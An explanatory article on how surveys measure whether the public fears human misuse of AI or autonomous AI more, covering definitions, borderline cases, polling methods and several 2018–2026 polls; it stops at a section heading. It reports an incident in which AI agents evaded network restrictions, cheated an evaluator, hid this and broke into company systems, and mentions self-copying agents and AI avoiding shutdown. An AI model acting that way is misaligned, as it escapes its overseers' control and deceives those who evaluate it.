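# Human misuse or autonomous AI: what the public believes would cause an AI disaster

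## What "human misuse" and "autonomous AI" mean in surveys

Surveys about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often distinguish between two possible causes of an AI disaster. "Human misuse" means that a person uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance a terrorist who uses one to plan an attack. "Autonomous AI" means that the system itself causes harm by doing something nobody told it to do. Some pollsters make people choose between the two, as in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Others ask about each danger separately, or let people describe their fears in their own words.

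Human misuse and autonomous AI call for different remedies. Keeping dangerous tools away from criminals does little about a system that its makers cannot steer. Better engineering might help with that, but it does little about a criminal whose system works perfectly. The terms still need some care, because some disasters fit both answers and others fit neither.

### The terms

Human misuse is harm that people cause by deliberately using AI to hurt, defraud, attack or dominate others. A common example is voice-cloning fraud, in which scammers imitate an executive or a family member to trick the victim into sending money. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes documented cases of this fraud.

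Autonomous AI harm comes from an AI system acting on its own, without anyone intending the harm. Experts usually attribute it to misalignment, a mismatch between the goals a system pursues and those its makers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to go there rather than to collect the coin.

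A misaligned system is not necessarily dangerous, as the coin experiment shows. The larger fear is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. One example would be an agent that copied itself onto outside computers, so that switching off the original would not stop it. Experts differ on how strictly to define loss of control. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses the term when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They also describe a passive form, in which people hand so many decisions to AI that they lose control without any system resisting them.

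Two further terms cover disasters that involve neither a hostile user nor an AI system with hostile goals. An accident is harm from an AI system that fails or that someone deploys badly, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits somebody. Structural risk is harm that arises from how AI changes competition, power or institutions, with no single culprit. For example, if AI made it easier to find an enemy's hidden nuclear missiles, a government that feared losing its own might fire first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

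### How experts divide the risks

The missile example comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), an essay for the national-security site Lawfare that set out the division into misuse, accident and structure. Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, meaning the person who abused the technology or the system that misbehaved, when the causes often lie further back. They pointed to one reading of the First World War, in which Europe's interlocking railway timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. On that reading, the railways contributed to the war without being misused or malfunctioning.

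They tell the categories apart by imagining a change in one party's behaviour. The risk of misuse falls if a malicious person loses their motive or access, and the risk of an accident falls if an engineer is more careful. Changing one party's behaviour barely changes a structural risk, because somebody else in the same position would face the same pressures. They compared structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the avalanche.

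Autonomous AI is not a separate category in this scheme. Zwetsloot and Dafoe defined accidents as harms from AI systems "behaving in unintended ways", which covers both a car that misreads the road and an agent that pursues a goal of its own. In the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues divide the risks in much the same way, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers fraud and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability as well as loss of control. The systemic risks are lost jobs and the erosion of people's capacity to make their own choices. The report describes these categories as "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive".

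The contrast pollsters often draw, between malicious people and AI acting alone, is narrower than the usual expert one, but others draw it too. In a passage that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, the South Korean internet company NAVER sorts the harms people worry about into "loss of control" and "misuse". NAVER then separately mentions AI's technological limitations, which would cause most accidents.

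### Three borderline cases

Suppose a criminal releases an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, and instructs it to lock one company's files for ransom. The agent spreads to a hospital that the criminal never named, and patients die. The attack on the company is plainly misuse, but the deaths are harder to classify because the criminal wanted a different harm and the agent went beyond its instructions. Many people would reasonably hold the criminal responsible for all of it, but that judgement about blame leaves open what the agent did. Bengio and colleagues allow for a case where misuse and loss of control overlap even more, in which somebody misuses an AI system by designing or instructing it to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that humans should have less of it.

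The second case is a company that deploys a system it knows to be unreliable. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Nobody at Uber wanted to hurt anyone, and the car had no goal of its own. "Accident" is the nearest label, but it fits poorly because people took the risk knowingly. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed negligent but unintended disasters between accident and misuse. Another, the AI safety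 researcher Rohin Shah, replied that calling something an accident does not rule out blame, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them.

Informed readers can interpret the same event very differently, as a dispute from 2026 shows. Between May and July, AI agents in cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "No human directed the individual steps," the UN panel wrote in its summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, treating the episode as a warning about misaligned agents. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) replied in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the system had done what its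 makers built it to do. They argued that harmful shortcuts follow when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and leaves the rules weak.

That description is close to what other researchers mean by misalignment, and the panel conceded that basic cybersecurity practices had been neglected. The disagreement is less about what happened than about who is responsible. Someone who had followed the incident closely would struggle to choose between "humans using AI to do harm" and "autonomous AI", because the agents acted without step-by-step direction, a company built them and failed to contain them, and nobody set out to attack Hugging Face.

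The third case is a state that hands weapons decisions to AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who expected the United States to do this only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed". Suppose competitive pressure leads two rival states to hand over these decisions, and a border incident sets their systems firing at each other before any officer can step in, starting a war that neither government wanted. On a broad reading this is misuse, because both governments chose to deploy the weapons. The systems were not misaligned, since they followed their orders, but people could still naturally say afterwards that AI had started the war.

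Two questions sort these cases: whether anybody wanted harm, and whether the AI did something that nobody intended. They give four combinations.

| | The AI did what people intended | The AI did something nobody intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone wanted harm** | Voice-cloning fraud | The criminal's agent that reaches a hospital |
| **No one wanted the harm** | Automated weapons that turn a clash into a war | A misaligned agent; a car that misreads the road; a company's unreliable system |

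A two-way question offers the top left cell and part of the bottom right one. The Pew Research Center's guide *Writing Survey Questions* advises that the options in a closed question should cover all reasonable answers and should not overlap. Human misuse and autonomous AI don't meet either condition, because the criminal's agent belongs under both and the automated war fits neither well. People who have such cases in mind must still pick an option or decline to answer. Those who pick "humans" may therefore be thinking of terrorists, careless companies or reckless governments, and some who pick "AI" may mean only software that breaks.

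The wording of an answer option can also affect which one people choose. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, complained that the panel's definition of AI separates designers and developers from the systems they build. The answer option "autonomous AI agents" does something similar because it doesn't mention who made them. A respondent who mainly blames the companies could reasonably choose either option.

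### How surveys ask the question

Pollsters have three main ways of asking. A forced-choice question makes the respondent pick one of the dangers as the greater. It yields a ranking and nothing about strength of feeling: a person terrified of both dangers and a person barely troubled by either can give the same answer. (Pew also uses "forced choice" for something else, a list on which respondents must answer every item instead of ticking those that apply. That is closer to the next format.)

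When respondents rate each danger separately, they can rate all of them high. The ratings show how widespread each worry is, but often don't show which worry would rank first if people had to choose. When respondents are asked to agree or disagree with a statement, some tend to agree regardless of its content, and Pew Research Center reports that this tendency is stronger among less educated and less informed people. Question order also matters, because people who have just been asked about killer robots may still be thinking about them when they reach a question about fraud. Many pollsters therefore shuffle the items, which spreads this effect evenly but doesn't remove it.

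Open-ended questions let people answer in their own words, and researchers then sort the answers into categories. The answers reflect what was already on people's minds. Pew compared open-ended questions with lists after the 2008 US presidential election by asking voters which one issue had mattered most to them. When interviewers read out a list that included the economy, 58% chose it, but when people had to think of an issue themselves, 35% named it. If people don't mention a topic in an open-ended survey, that is therefore weak evidence that they don't care about it. Researchers also face the borderline cases again when they sort the answers, since they have to decide where "companies letting AI get out of hand" belongs.

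A survey questions a small part of a population to estimate the views of the whole. A representative sample resembles the population in the ways that matter for the question, such as age, education and region. The surest way to get one is a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of inclusion (SurveyUSA, 2017). Many online polls rely on volunteers instead. Pollsters can then weight the answers, counting some people more and others less until the sample matches the population on known characteristics. Weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured, which in surveys about AI may include how much time people spend using it.

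The margin of error is how far a result might differ from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, it is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) at the usual 95% confidence level, so if pollsters drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would give a result within that distance of the true figure. With 1,000 respondents and a share near one half, the margin is about 3 percentage points.

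When a survey question makes people choose between dangers, the gap between two answers has a larger margin of error than either answer alone. If 45% of 1,000 people picked one danger and 40% picked the other, the margin of error on that five-point lead would be nearly 6 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

Published margins of error also deserve some suspicion. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, notes in *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023) that weighting can make the true margin substantially larger than the simple formula suggests. The formula does not strictly apply to polls of volunteers, so some pollsters publish a "credibility interval" instead, which AAPOR urged readers to treat with caution in a 2012 statement. Even for good probability samples, AAPOR says in *Building trust through more realistic expectations*, the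 reported margin is usually too small. It does not account for errors caused by the wording of the question.

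## Polls that ask people to choose between the two dangers

In late September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked American adults whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Humans were the greater concern for 52%, and the agents for 33%. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion. Among those who chose one of the two, about 61% chose humans and 39% chose the agents.

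In the same poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 33% chose autonomous agents. The two questions measure different things, and many people evidently hold both worries.

### How firm the lead is

The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Quinnipiac normally polls by telephone. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology*, live interviewers call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers, which can include unlisted ones, and try each unanswered number at least three times. Quinnipiac then weights the answers to match census figures for gender, age, education, race and region. The result is a probability sample, although people who answer and agree to an interview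 may still differ from those who don't.

The simple formula gives a margin of error of 2.8 points for a sample of this size. The published margin is 3.5 points, probably because it allows for weighting. The lead of humans over agents is the difference between two answers to the same question, with shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, so its margin is 1.96 × √((*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²)/*n*). With 52% choosing humans and 33% choosing agents, that comes to 5.1 points, or about 6 points with the same allowance for weighting, so the 19-point lead is far too large to be due to chance.

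The 12% who gave no opinion could not have reversed the result either. If they had all chosen autonomous agents, humans would still have led by 52% to 45%. Some of them may have found it hard to choose between the two. Only about 2% of respondents gave no answer when asked how concerned they were about human survival, but 13% gave none on the poll's other two-way question, whether AI would do more harm or more good in their daily lives. Quinnipiac reported no separate figure for people who feared humans and agents equally, so anyone who said "both" may be among the 12%.

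### Ranking and strength of feeling

Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at Quinnipiac's School of Computing and Engineering, said in the Quinnipiac University Poll release that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The poll shows only that many more Americans put that worry first. It did not measure how much more each person worried about it.

The danger that most people choose in a poll can still have the lower average score. Suppose 85 people score each danger from 0 to 10. Fifty-two of them give human misuse a 7 and autonomous agents a 6. The other 33 give autonomous agents a 10 and human misuse a 2. If a pollster makes them choose the greater danger, human misuse wins by 52 to 33. Yet the average score is about 7.6 for autonomous agents and only 5.1 for human misuse, because the smaller group sees a much larger difference between the two dangers.

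Conversely, if the 52 felt strongly and the 33 were nearly indifferent, human misuse would be even further ahead than the vote suggests. Telling these cases apart requires separate ratings of the two dangers.

### How the worries overlap

On a separate question, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Even if all of the 33% who chose autonomous agents in the forced choice were among the 73% concerned about survival, at least 40% of adults were concerned about survival but did not rank autonomous agents as the greater concern. The true share could be as high as 67%, which is everyone who did not choose autonomous agents.

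The survival question, as Quinnipiac reported it, named no cause, so those 40% may include people who don't fear a rogue AI. For example, someone who expects terrorists to design a pandemic with a future AI system could be very concerned about survival without fearing autonomous agents. Neither the 73% nor the 33% measures the share of Americans who fear a machine takeover.

The same reasoning gives a minimum share of concerned people in each group. About 27% of adults were unconcerned about human survival or gave no answer. Even if all of them were among the 52% who chose humans as the greater danger, the other 25 percentage points would have to come from people who were concerned. So at least 48% of those who chose humans were also concerned about human survival. The table applies this calculation to four of the poll's results.

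| View | All adults | Minimum among those who chose humans | Minimum among those who chose agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | 48% | 18% |
| Little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% | 50% | 21% |
| Support independent safety standards for AI companies | 86% | 73% | 58% |
| Think it important that the US establish guardrails for AI | 91% | 83% | 73% |

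These are the lowest shares the published totals allow, give or take a point or two for rounding. The real shares are probably much closer to the figures for all adults. For instance, it would be strange if people who feared autonomous agents most were the least worried about human survival.

The last two rows matter most for policy. Whatever the detailed breakdown, a majority of each group must have supported independent safety standards. Only 9% of adults opposed them, even though the question specified that the standards would apply if they slowed AI development. People can support such standards without agreeing on which danger is greater, because an outside examiner could test both whether a model helps people build weapons and whether it tries to escape its makers' control.

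In other answers, 30% of adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also shows more support for slowing down than for stopping. According to Claims Journal, 81% thought safety should come before innovation. But 69% also agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China, and respondents did not have to choose between that and safety. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, a separate release on registered voters, reports that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails.

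The figures on trust are harder to connect to either danger. Among adults, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. Someone who mainly blames the companies could choose either option, so distrust of the industry may have added to both answers. We can't tell from the totals by how much.

Political party may also affect the choice. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. These figures measure how serious people think the risks are overall, though, and a Republican who worries less about AI in general might still rank the two dangers as a Democrat does.

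### The news about rogue agents

Quinnipiac introduced its results by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" but did not say which warnings it meant. They were most likely about the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which the UN panel and its critics interpreted differently. Claims Journal connects that incident and other security breaches to growing fears of a catastrophe, and says they led Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to promise to slow development of the most advanced models.

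Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, written for the Associated Press, that by the autumn the risk that powerful models might evade human control had become a mainstream political concern. Leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and President Trump was resisting one because of competition with China. In the poll the article described, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

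The interviews for the Quinnipiac poll took place while autonomous AI was prominent in the news. This may have raised the share who chose autonomous agents, though humans still led by a wide margin. The news could also have raised the share who chose humans, since people who followed the Hugging Face story and blamed OpenAI for it may have concluded that humans were the problem. Trump's agreement with AI executives on voluntary safety measures could not have influenced the answers, because it came on 29 September, two days after the interviews ended.

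### Comparisons with other polls

Finding out whether the news changed people's minds would require an earlier poll that offered the same two options. Several polls have asked similar two-way questions about AI, but with different options. An earlier Quinnipiac poll, reported in The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*, asked people to choose between AI threatening humanity and AI helping it. The table compares that question with the two from September 2026.

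| Poll | Larger answer | Smaller answer | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Quinnipiac poll, reported by The Hill | AI will threaten humanity: 54% | AI will help humanity: 31% | 15% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | AI will do more harm than good in daily life: 53% | More good than harm: 34% | 13% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | More concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity: 52% | More concerned about autonomous AI agents: 33% | 14% |

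The three splits are almost identical, so they are easy to confuse. In the first two rows, the smaller group is people who are hopeful about AI, while in the third it is people who are more concerned about autonomous agents. Only the third question compares human misuse with autonomous AI, so the first two can't be used as earlier measurements of opinion on that choice.

Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points since the previous April. In September the figure was 53%, a change well within the margin of error. Opinion had therefore shifted considerably before the Hugging Face incident, but it barely changed over the months that included it. Views on AI had not become fixed in general, since opposition to a new data centre in people's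 own community rose from 65% to 72% over the same months.

Only one poll has asked people to choose between humans and agents, so we can't tell whether opinion has changed. The 33% who chose autonomous agents could be a high point after a summer of alarming news, part of a long rise, or the usual level.

This is a common problem in research on attitudes to AI. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field using a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. They found a lack of high-quality surveys that track opinion over time. They also warned that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they sample and when they ask.

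The Quinnipiac result may not hold outside the United States either. Dreksler and colleagues concentrated on North America and Europe and urged caution about applying their findings elsewhere, because attitudes differ between countries. People in China and India, for example, are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain. People in a more optimistic country could still rank either human misuse or autonomous agents as the greater danger, and only a poll that offered them the same choice would show which.

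## Surveys that rate each danger separately

In mid-September 2026, about a week before the Quinnipiac University Poll's interviews, CBS News reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. An even larger share had another worry, most likely that people would use the models to do harm. Yet when Quinnipiac made people choose, only 33% put autonomous agents first.

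The two polls are compatible. If more than half of adults worry about AI acting on its own, and a third rank it as the greater danger, then at least 17% have the worry without ranking it first. A question that makes people choose one danger doesn't record that worry. The 17% is only a rough minimum, because CBS News described harm to "people" and Quinnipiac described harm to humanity. Someone could expect an AI agent to injure a few people without considering it a threat to humanity.

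Separate ratings also make it easier to track concern about one danger over time. In a forced choice, each respondent can pick only one danger, so alarming news about AI agents can reduce the share who choose human misuse even if nobody has become less afraid of criminals. With separate ratings, concern about agents would rise and concern about criminals would stay the same.

### Likelihood and risk in a German survey

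Some surveys ask for more than one rating of each danger. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate short statements about what AI would do or be within ten years. Each person rated 15 statements chosen at random from a set of 71. The participants came from an online pool and, as a group, resembled the German population in age, gender, education, employment and region.

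For each statement, people rated whether it would happen, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether they saw it as positive or negative. They answered on six-point scales between two opposites, such as "will not happen" and "will happen". Brauner and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. If the answers are evenly spaced, they become −100, −60, −20, +20, +60 and +100, so one step equals 40 points. A likelihood score of 67.7 therefore means that the average answer was slightly above the fifth of the six options, not that 67.7% of people expected something to happen.

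The table shows the statement about criminals and several about AI acting on its own or gaining power.

| "In 10 years, AI ..." | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 68.4 |
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | 33.6 | 52.8 |
| determines warfare | 23.8 | 66.4 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18.1 | 57.2 |
| considers humans as a threat | −11.6 | 39.3 |
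| destroys humanity | −19.8 | 42.3 |

Misuse by criminals had the highest risk score of all 71 statements and the second-highest likelihood score, just behind self-driving cars. AI beyond human control ranked eighth for risk but around the middle of the list for likelihood. The two statements differed by about 50 points for likelihood (about one and a quarter steps on the original scale) and about 11 points for risk (little more than a quarter of a step).

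The 11-point gap in risk is small enough that chance might explain much of it. Because each person rated only 15 statements, each statement received about 230 ratings. The margin of error for a difference between two statements is roughly 1.96 × *s* × √(2/*n*), where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary, and *n* is the number of ratings per statement. Across the whole survey, *s* was 66.7 for likelihood and 56.4 for risk, which gives margins of about 12 and 10 points. The risk gap is barely larger than its margin of error, while the likelihood gap is four times its margin.

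On these figures, Germans rated criminal misuse and uncontrollable AI as similarly risky, but misuse as much more likely. That could help explain why more Americans choose humans over AI when they have to pick one, since someone who thinks two dangers are equally serious has good reason to worry more about the likelier one.

This interpretation depends on people having judged risk separately from likelihood, which they mostly seem to have done. Across the 71 statements, Brauner and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two (0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). For instance, people thought AI was unlikely to make political decisions (a score of −17.0) but gave the idea a risk score of 62.8.

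"Destroys humanity" received a risk score 15 points lower than AI that humans can no longer control, although the end of humanity would surely be worse. Perhaps some people found the idea too far-fetched to rate as risky. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures quick reactions to short statements, not careful assessments. If how likely the more extreme statements seemed did affect their risk ratings, it may also explain part of the 11-point gap, and the perceived difference in severity would be even smaller.

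People rated the risk to themselves, but asking about the risk to society instead would probably have made little difference. The choice could matter because criminals who use AI could defraud any of us at any time, whereas uncontrollable AI sounds like a problem for society. However, the survey also had a scale for harm to society, and its scores followed the personal ones so closely (a correlation of 0.93) that the researchers left it out of their analysis.

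A more serious objection is that the two statements describe events of different sizes. A single successful scam makes it true that criminals have misused AI, and there had been many by 2024, but no event that small would make it true that humans can no longer control AI. The gap in rated likelihood therefore partly reflects how much has to happen for each statement to come true. If respondents had rated the likelihood that terrorists would use AI to kill millions of people, the result might have been much closer to 18 than to 68. The German ratings show that people expect misuse of some kind, but not whether they think a misuse *disaster* is more likely than an autonomous one.

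The same survey asked people to choose the most important focus for governing AI. Human control and supervision of its use and development came first with 45.3%, far ahead of transparency (13.0%) and "robustness and security" (4.7%). This result is compatible with the modest likelihood score for uncontrollable AI. Supervising how people use AI would also restrain criminals, and some people may rate loss of control as unlikely because they expect humans to keep supervising these systems.

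Brauner and colleagues published their results in December 2024, well before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. If people rate the two dangers differently mainly because they think fraud is more likely than loss of control, incidents like that should narrow the gap, since they make loss of control seem more likely without making fraud seem less likely. Repeating the survey now would be a good test of this.

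### American ratings of particular dangers

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) reports an early US survey, in which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 adults in 2018 about 13 challenges in governing AI. Respondents rated how likely each challenge was to affect many Americans within ten years, and how important it was for companies and governments to manage it. Surveillance, fake and harmful online content, cyberattacks and data privacy were rated highest. Value alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values) and critical failures of AI systems were not among the top four, though respondents considered all 13 challenges important.

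The first three leading challenges mostly involve people using AI against other people. But in 2018 ChatGPT did not exist, and few respondents could have had experience with an AI system that carried out tasks by itself.

A more recent survey produced a similar ranking. In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 people in the United States to rate 16 concerns about AI (Travis M., *Study Report*). They saw the concerns one at a time in random order and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

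Misinformation caused the most concern, followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. These are largely forms of human misuse. The study defined authoritarian control, for example, as regimes or other powerful groups using AI to surveil people, manipulate them and suppress freedoms. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" came seventh, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, came thirteenth.

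Many concerns with neighbouring ranks had overlapping margins of error, so their exact order means little. But only the fourth concern, lost jobs, had a margin that overlapped with any of the top three, so misinformation, scams and authoritarian control rank clearly above ceded control and superintelligence.

Authoritarian control, which is misuse on a very large scale, ranked ten places above superintelligence, so everyday fraud can't be the only reason that misuse ranks high in these lists. Authoritarian control may still rank higher partly because it seems more likely. Travis M. classed superintelligence among the concerns most closely tied to "highly speculative future developments", whereas governments already use facial recognition to find people in crowds.

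Americans worried more about ceding control to AI, the passive kind of loss of control, than about a superintelligence that gains power over civilisation. People in Germany thought it fairly likely that AI would make independent decisions affecting their lives, less likely that humans would lose control of AI altogether, and unlikely that AI would destroy humanity. In both countries, people seem to have found the less dramatic versions of autonomous AI easier to believe in.

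Some of the 16 concerns don't fit clearly under either human misuse or autonomous AI. The study defined "slaughterbots", which came sixth, as weapons that find and kill people "without meaningful human oversight". Somebody must still build and launch them, so participants who rated them highly could have feared armies or the machines themselves. The superintelligence item was also ambiguous. About half the participants read a longer description of each concern, and the one for superintelligence included both the possibility that a single person who controlled such a system might control the world and the question of whether anyone could control it at all.

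The 403 participants came from Positly, Clearer Thinking's platform for recruiting volunteers, and about three quarters of them said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI. The study is therefore better evidence of how concerns relate to each other than of exactly how concerned Americans are.

A larger survey from almost the same time found hardly any difference in how people rated misuse and autonomous AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covers 2,000 American adults interviewed between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, published it. Respondents read about "Expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts, and "Superhuman AI", which far exceeds them. They then judged whether various risks were good reasons not to develop each kind.

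The table gives the share of respondents who called each risk a good reason. It also compares people who scored high and low on a 16-question quiz about what AI can already do.

| Risk | Kind of AI | All adults | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways | Expert-level | 64% | 72% | 56% |
| Military surveillance and automated weapons | Expert-level | 61% | 69% | 52% |
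| Systems becoming impossible to control | Superhuman | 66% | 77% | 52% |
| Power concentrated in whoever creates the technology | Superhuman | 65% | 75% | 48% |

Autonomous AI is ahead by three points in one pair and by one point in the other. Gaps this small are weak evidence for a ranking, particularly as the misuse items are imperfect measures of misuse. Military surveillance is a deliberate use of AI, but some people consider it legitimate. Concentrated power could result from a deliberate attempt to dominate others, but it could also result from ordinary commercial success, which would make it a structural risk. Neither list mentioned criminals or terrorists.

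The question's wording may also have raised the ratings for autonomous AI relative to military AI, because it asked for reasons not to develop the technology. Not building a system is an obvious precaution if it might pursue harmful goals of its own, but if a hostile army might use it, some people will want their own country to build it first. In the same survey, 60% of respondents called competition with other countries a good reason to develop Expert-level AI. A respondent could therefore be very frightened of military AI and still reject it as a reason to stop development.

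The descriptions that people read before the Bryson Gillette survey's ratings may also have affected their answers. Expert-level AI was defined as "autonomous AI systems that can independently pursue complex goals", which brings autonomy to mind. Clearer Thinking's study is somewhat reassuring, because participants who read longer descriptions with examples gave ratings only 0.14 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, that experiment only compared long descriptions with short ones, and everybody in the Bryson Gillette survey read the same text.

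High scorers on the quiz were much more likely than low scorers to accept each risk in the table. The gap was 16 or 17 points for the Expert-level risks and 25 or 27 points for the Superhuman ones, so at each level it was almost the same for autonomous AI as for human use. Greater knowledge, at least as this quiz measured it, went with more concern about both dangers.

The quiz counted people as correct if they said that AI could already deceive humans and take steps to avoid being shut down. Anyone who believes both already has some reason to fear loss of control, so the scoring itself created part of the connection between knowledge and concern. Clearer Thinking instead asked people to rate their own knowledge, and found no relationship with their overall concern.

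### The tendency to rate everything high

Respondents to the Bryson Gillette survey judged 12 risks, six for each kind of AI. Between 59% and 66% called each one a good reason not to develop the technology. The results fell within this narrow range even though the risks, which included mass unemployment, human extinction and changes to society's values, differ greatly in severity and probability.

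In the German survey, 68 of the 71 statements scored above zero for risk. The exceptions were the statements that AI would be humorous, create valuable art and keep elderly people company. Brauner and colleagues suggest that their choice of statements, many of them plainly negative, may have contributed to the pessimistic overall result. But that can't fully explain it, because even "improves our health" scored above zero, at 5.2.

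Travis M. found that the ratings of every pair of concerns were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48. One dominant factor accounted for about 50% of the variation in the ratings, close to the 51% expected if all 16 ratings were equally correlated at 0.48. Roughly half of the variation in people's answers therefore reflects how concerned they were about AI in general.

One explanation is that people judge whatever danger a pollster mentions by their overall attitude to AI. Another is that some people habitually choose high numbers, or tick the same side of every scale to finish faster. The German data favour the first. People who rated AI as riskier also rated it as less useful (a correlation of −0.64). If they had just been ticking the same side of every scale, their likelihood ratings should have followed their risk ratings about as closely, but that correlation was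 only 0.21. The researchers had also removed anyone who failed an attention check or finished in less than a third of the typical time.

A high rating for one danger doesn't show that people are especially worried about that danger. If a poll reports only that most people worry about rogue AI, they may worry just as much about misinformation, unemployment and a dozen other things. To find out whether rogue AI worries people more or less than other dangers, researchers have to compare its rating with the ratings the same people gave those dangers. Suppose one person rates scams 4 and superintelligence 3, while another rates them 2 and 1. The first person is more worried about AI in general, but both rate scams one point higher than superintelligence, so comparing the gaps removes the difference in their overall attitudes.

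The positive correlations also suggest that people who fear misuse tend to fear autonomous AI too, which a forced-choice question can't show. The Bryson Gillette results can be used to estimate roughly how many people fear both. Since 64% accepted harmful goals as a reason not to develop Expert-level AI and 61% accepted military surveillance and weapons, between 25% and 61% of adults must have accepted both. If the two answers were unrelated, the expected share would be 0.64 × 0.61, or 39%. If two yes-or-no answers with shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ have a correlation *r*, the expected share is *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). Using the average correlation of 0.48 from Clearer Thinking's study gives about 50%. That correlation comes from different questions and a five-point scale, so the true share could easily be several points higher or lower. Still, people who accept both reasons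 probably far outnumber those who accept only one.

Ratings work less well for the most worried people. Someone who gives both scams and superintelligence the highest rating may still fear one much more, but the scale can't show the difference. For these people, a forced choice adds information, provided the pollster also asks for ratings. The Quinnipiac poll came close to this design but didn't ask people to rate the two dangers separately.

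## Surveys that ask which people would do the harm

The 52% of Americans in the Quinnipiac University Poll who worried more about humans than about AI agents may have had different people in mind, such as a scammer, a terrorist, a foreign army, a technology company or their own government. The difference matters for policy because limiting access to the most capable models might stop a terrorist but would do little about the company that built them.

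Surveys from 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence about each group, nearly all of it American. There is much more evidence about companies and foreign governments than about terrorists.

### Malice, motive and competence

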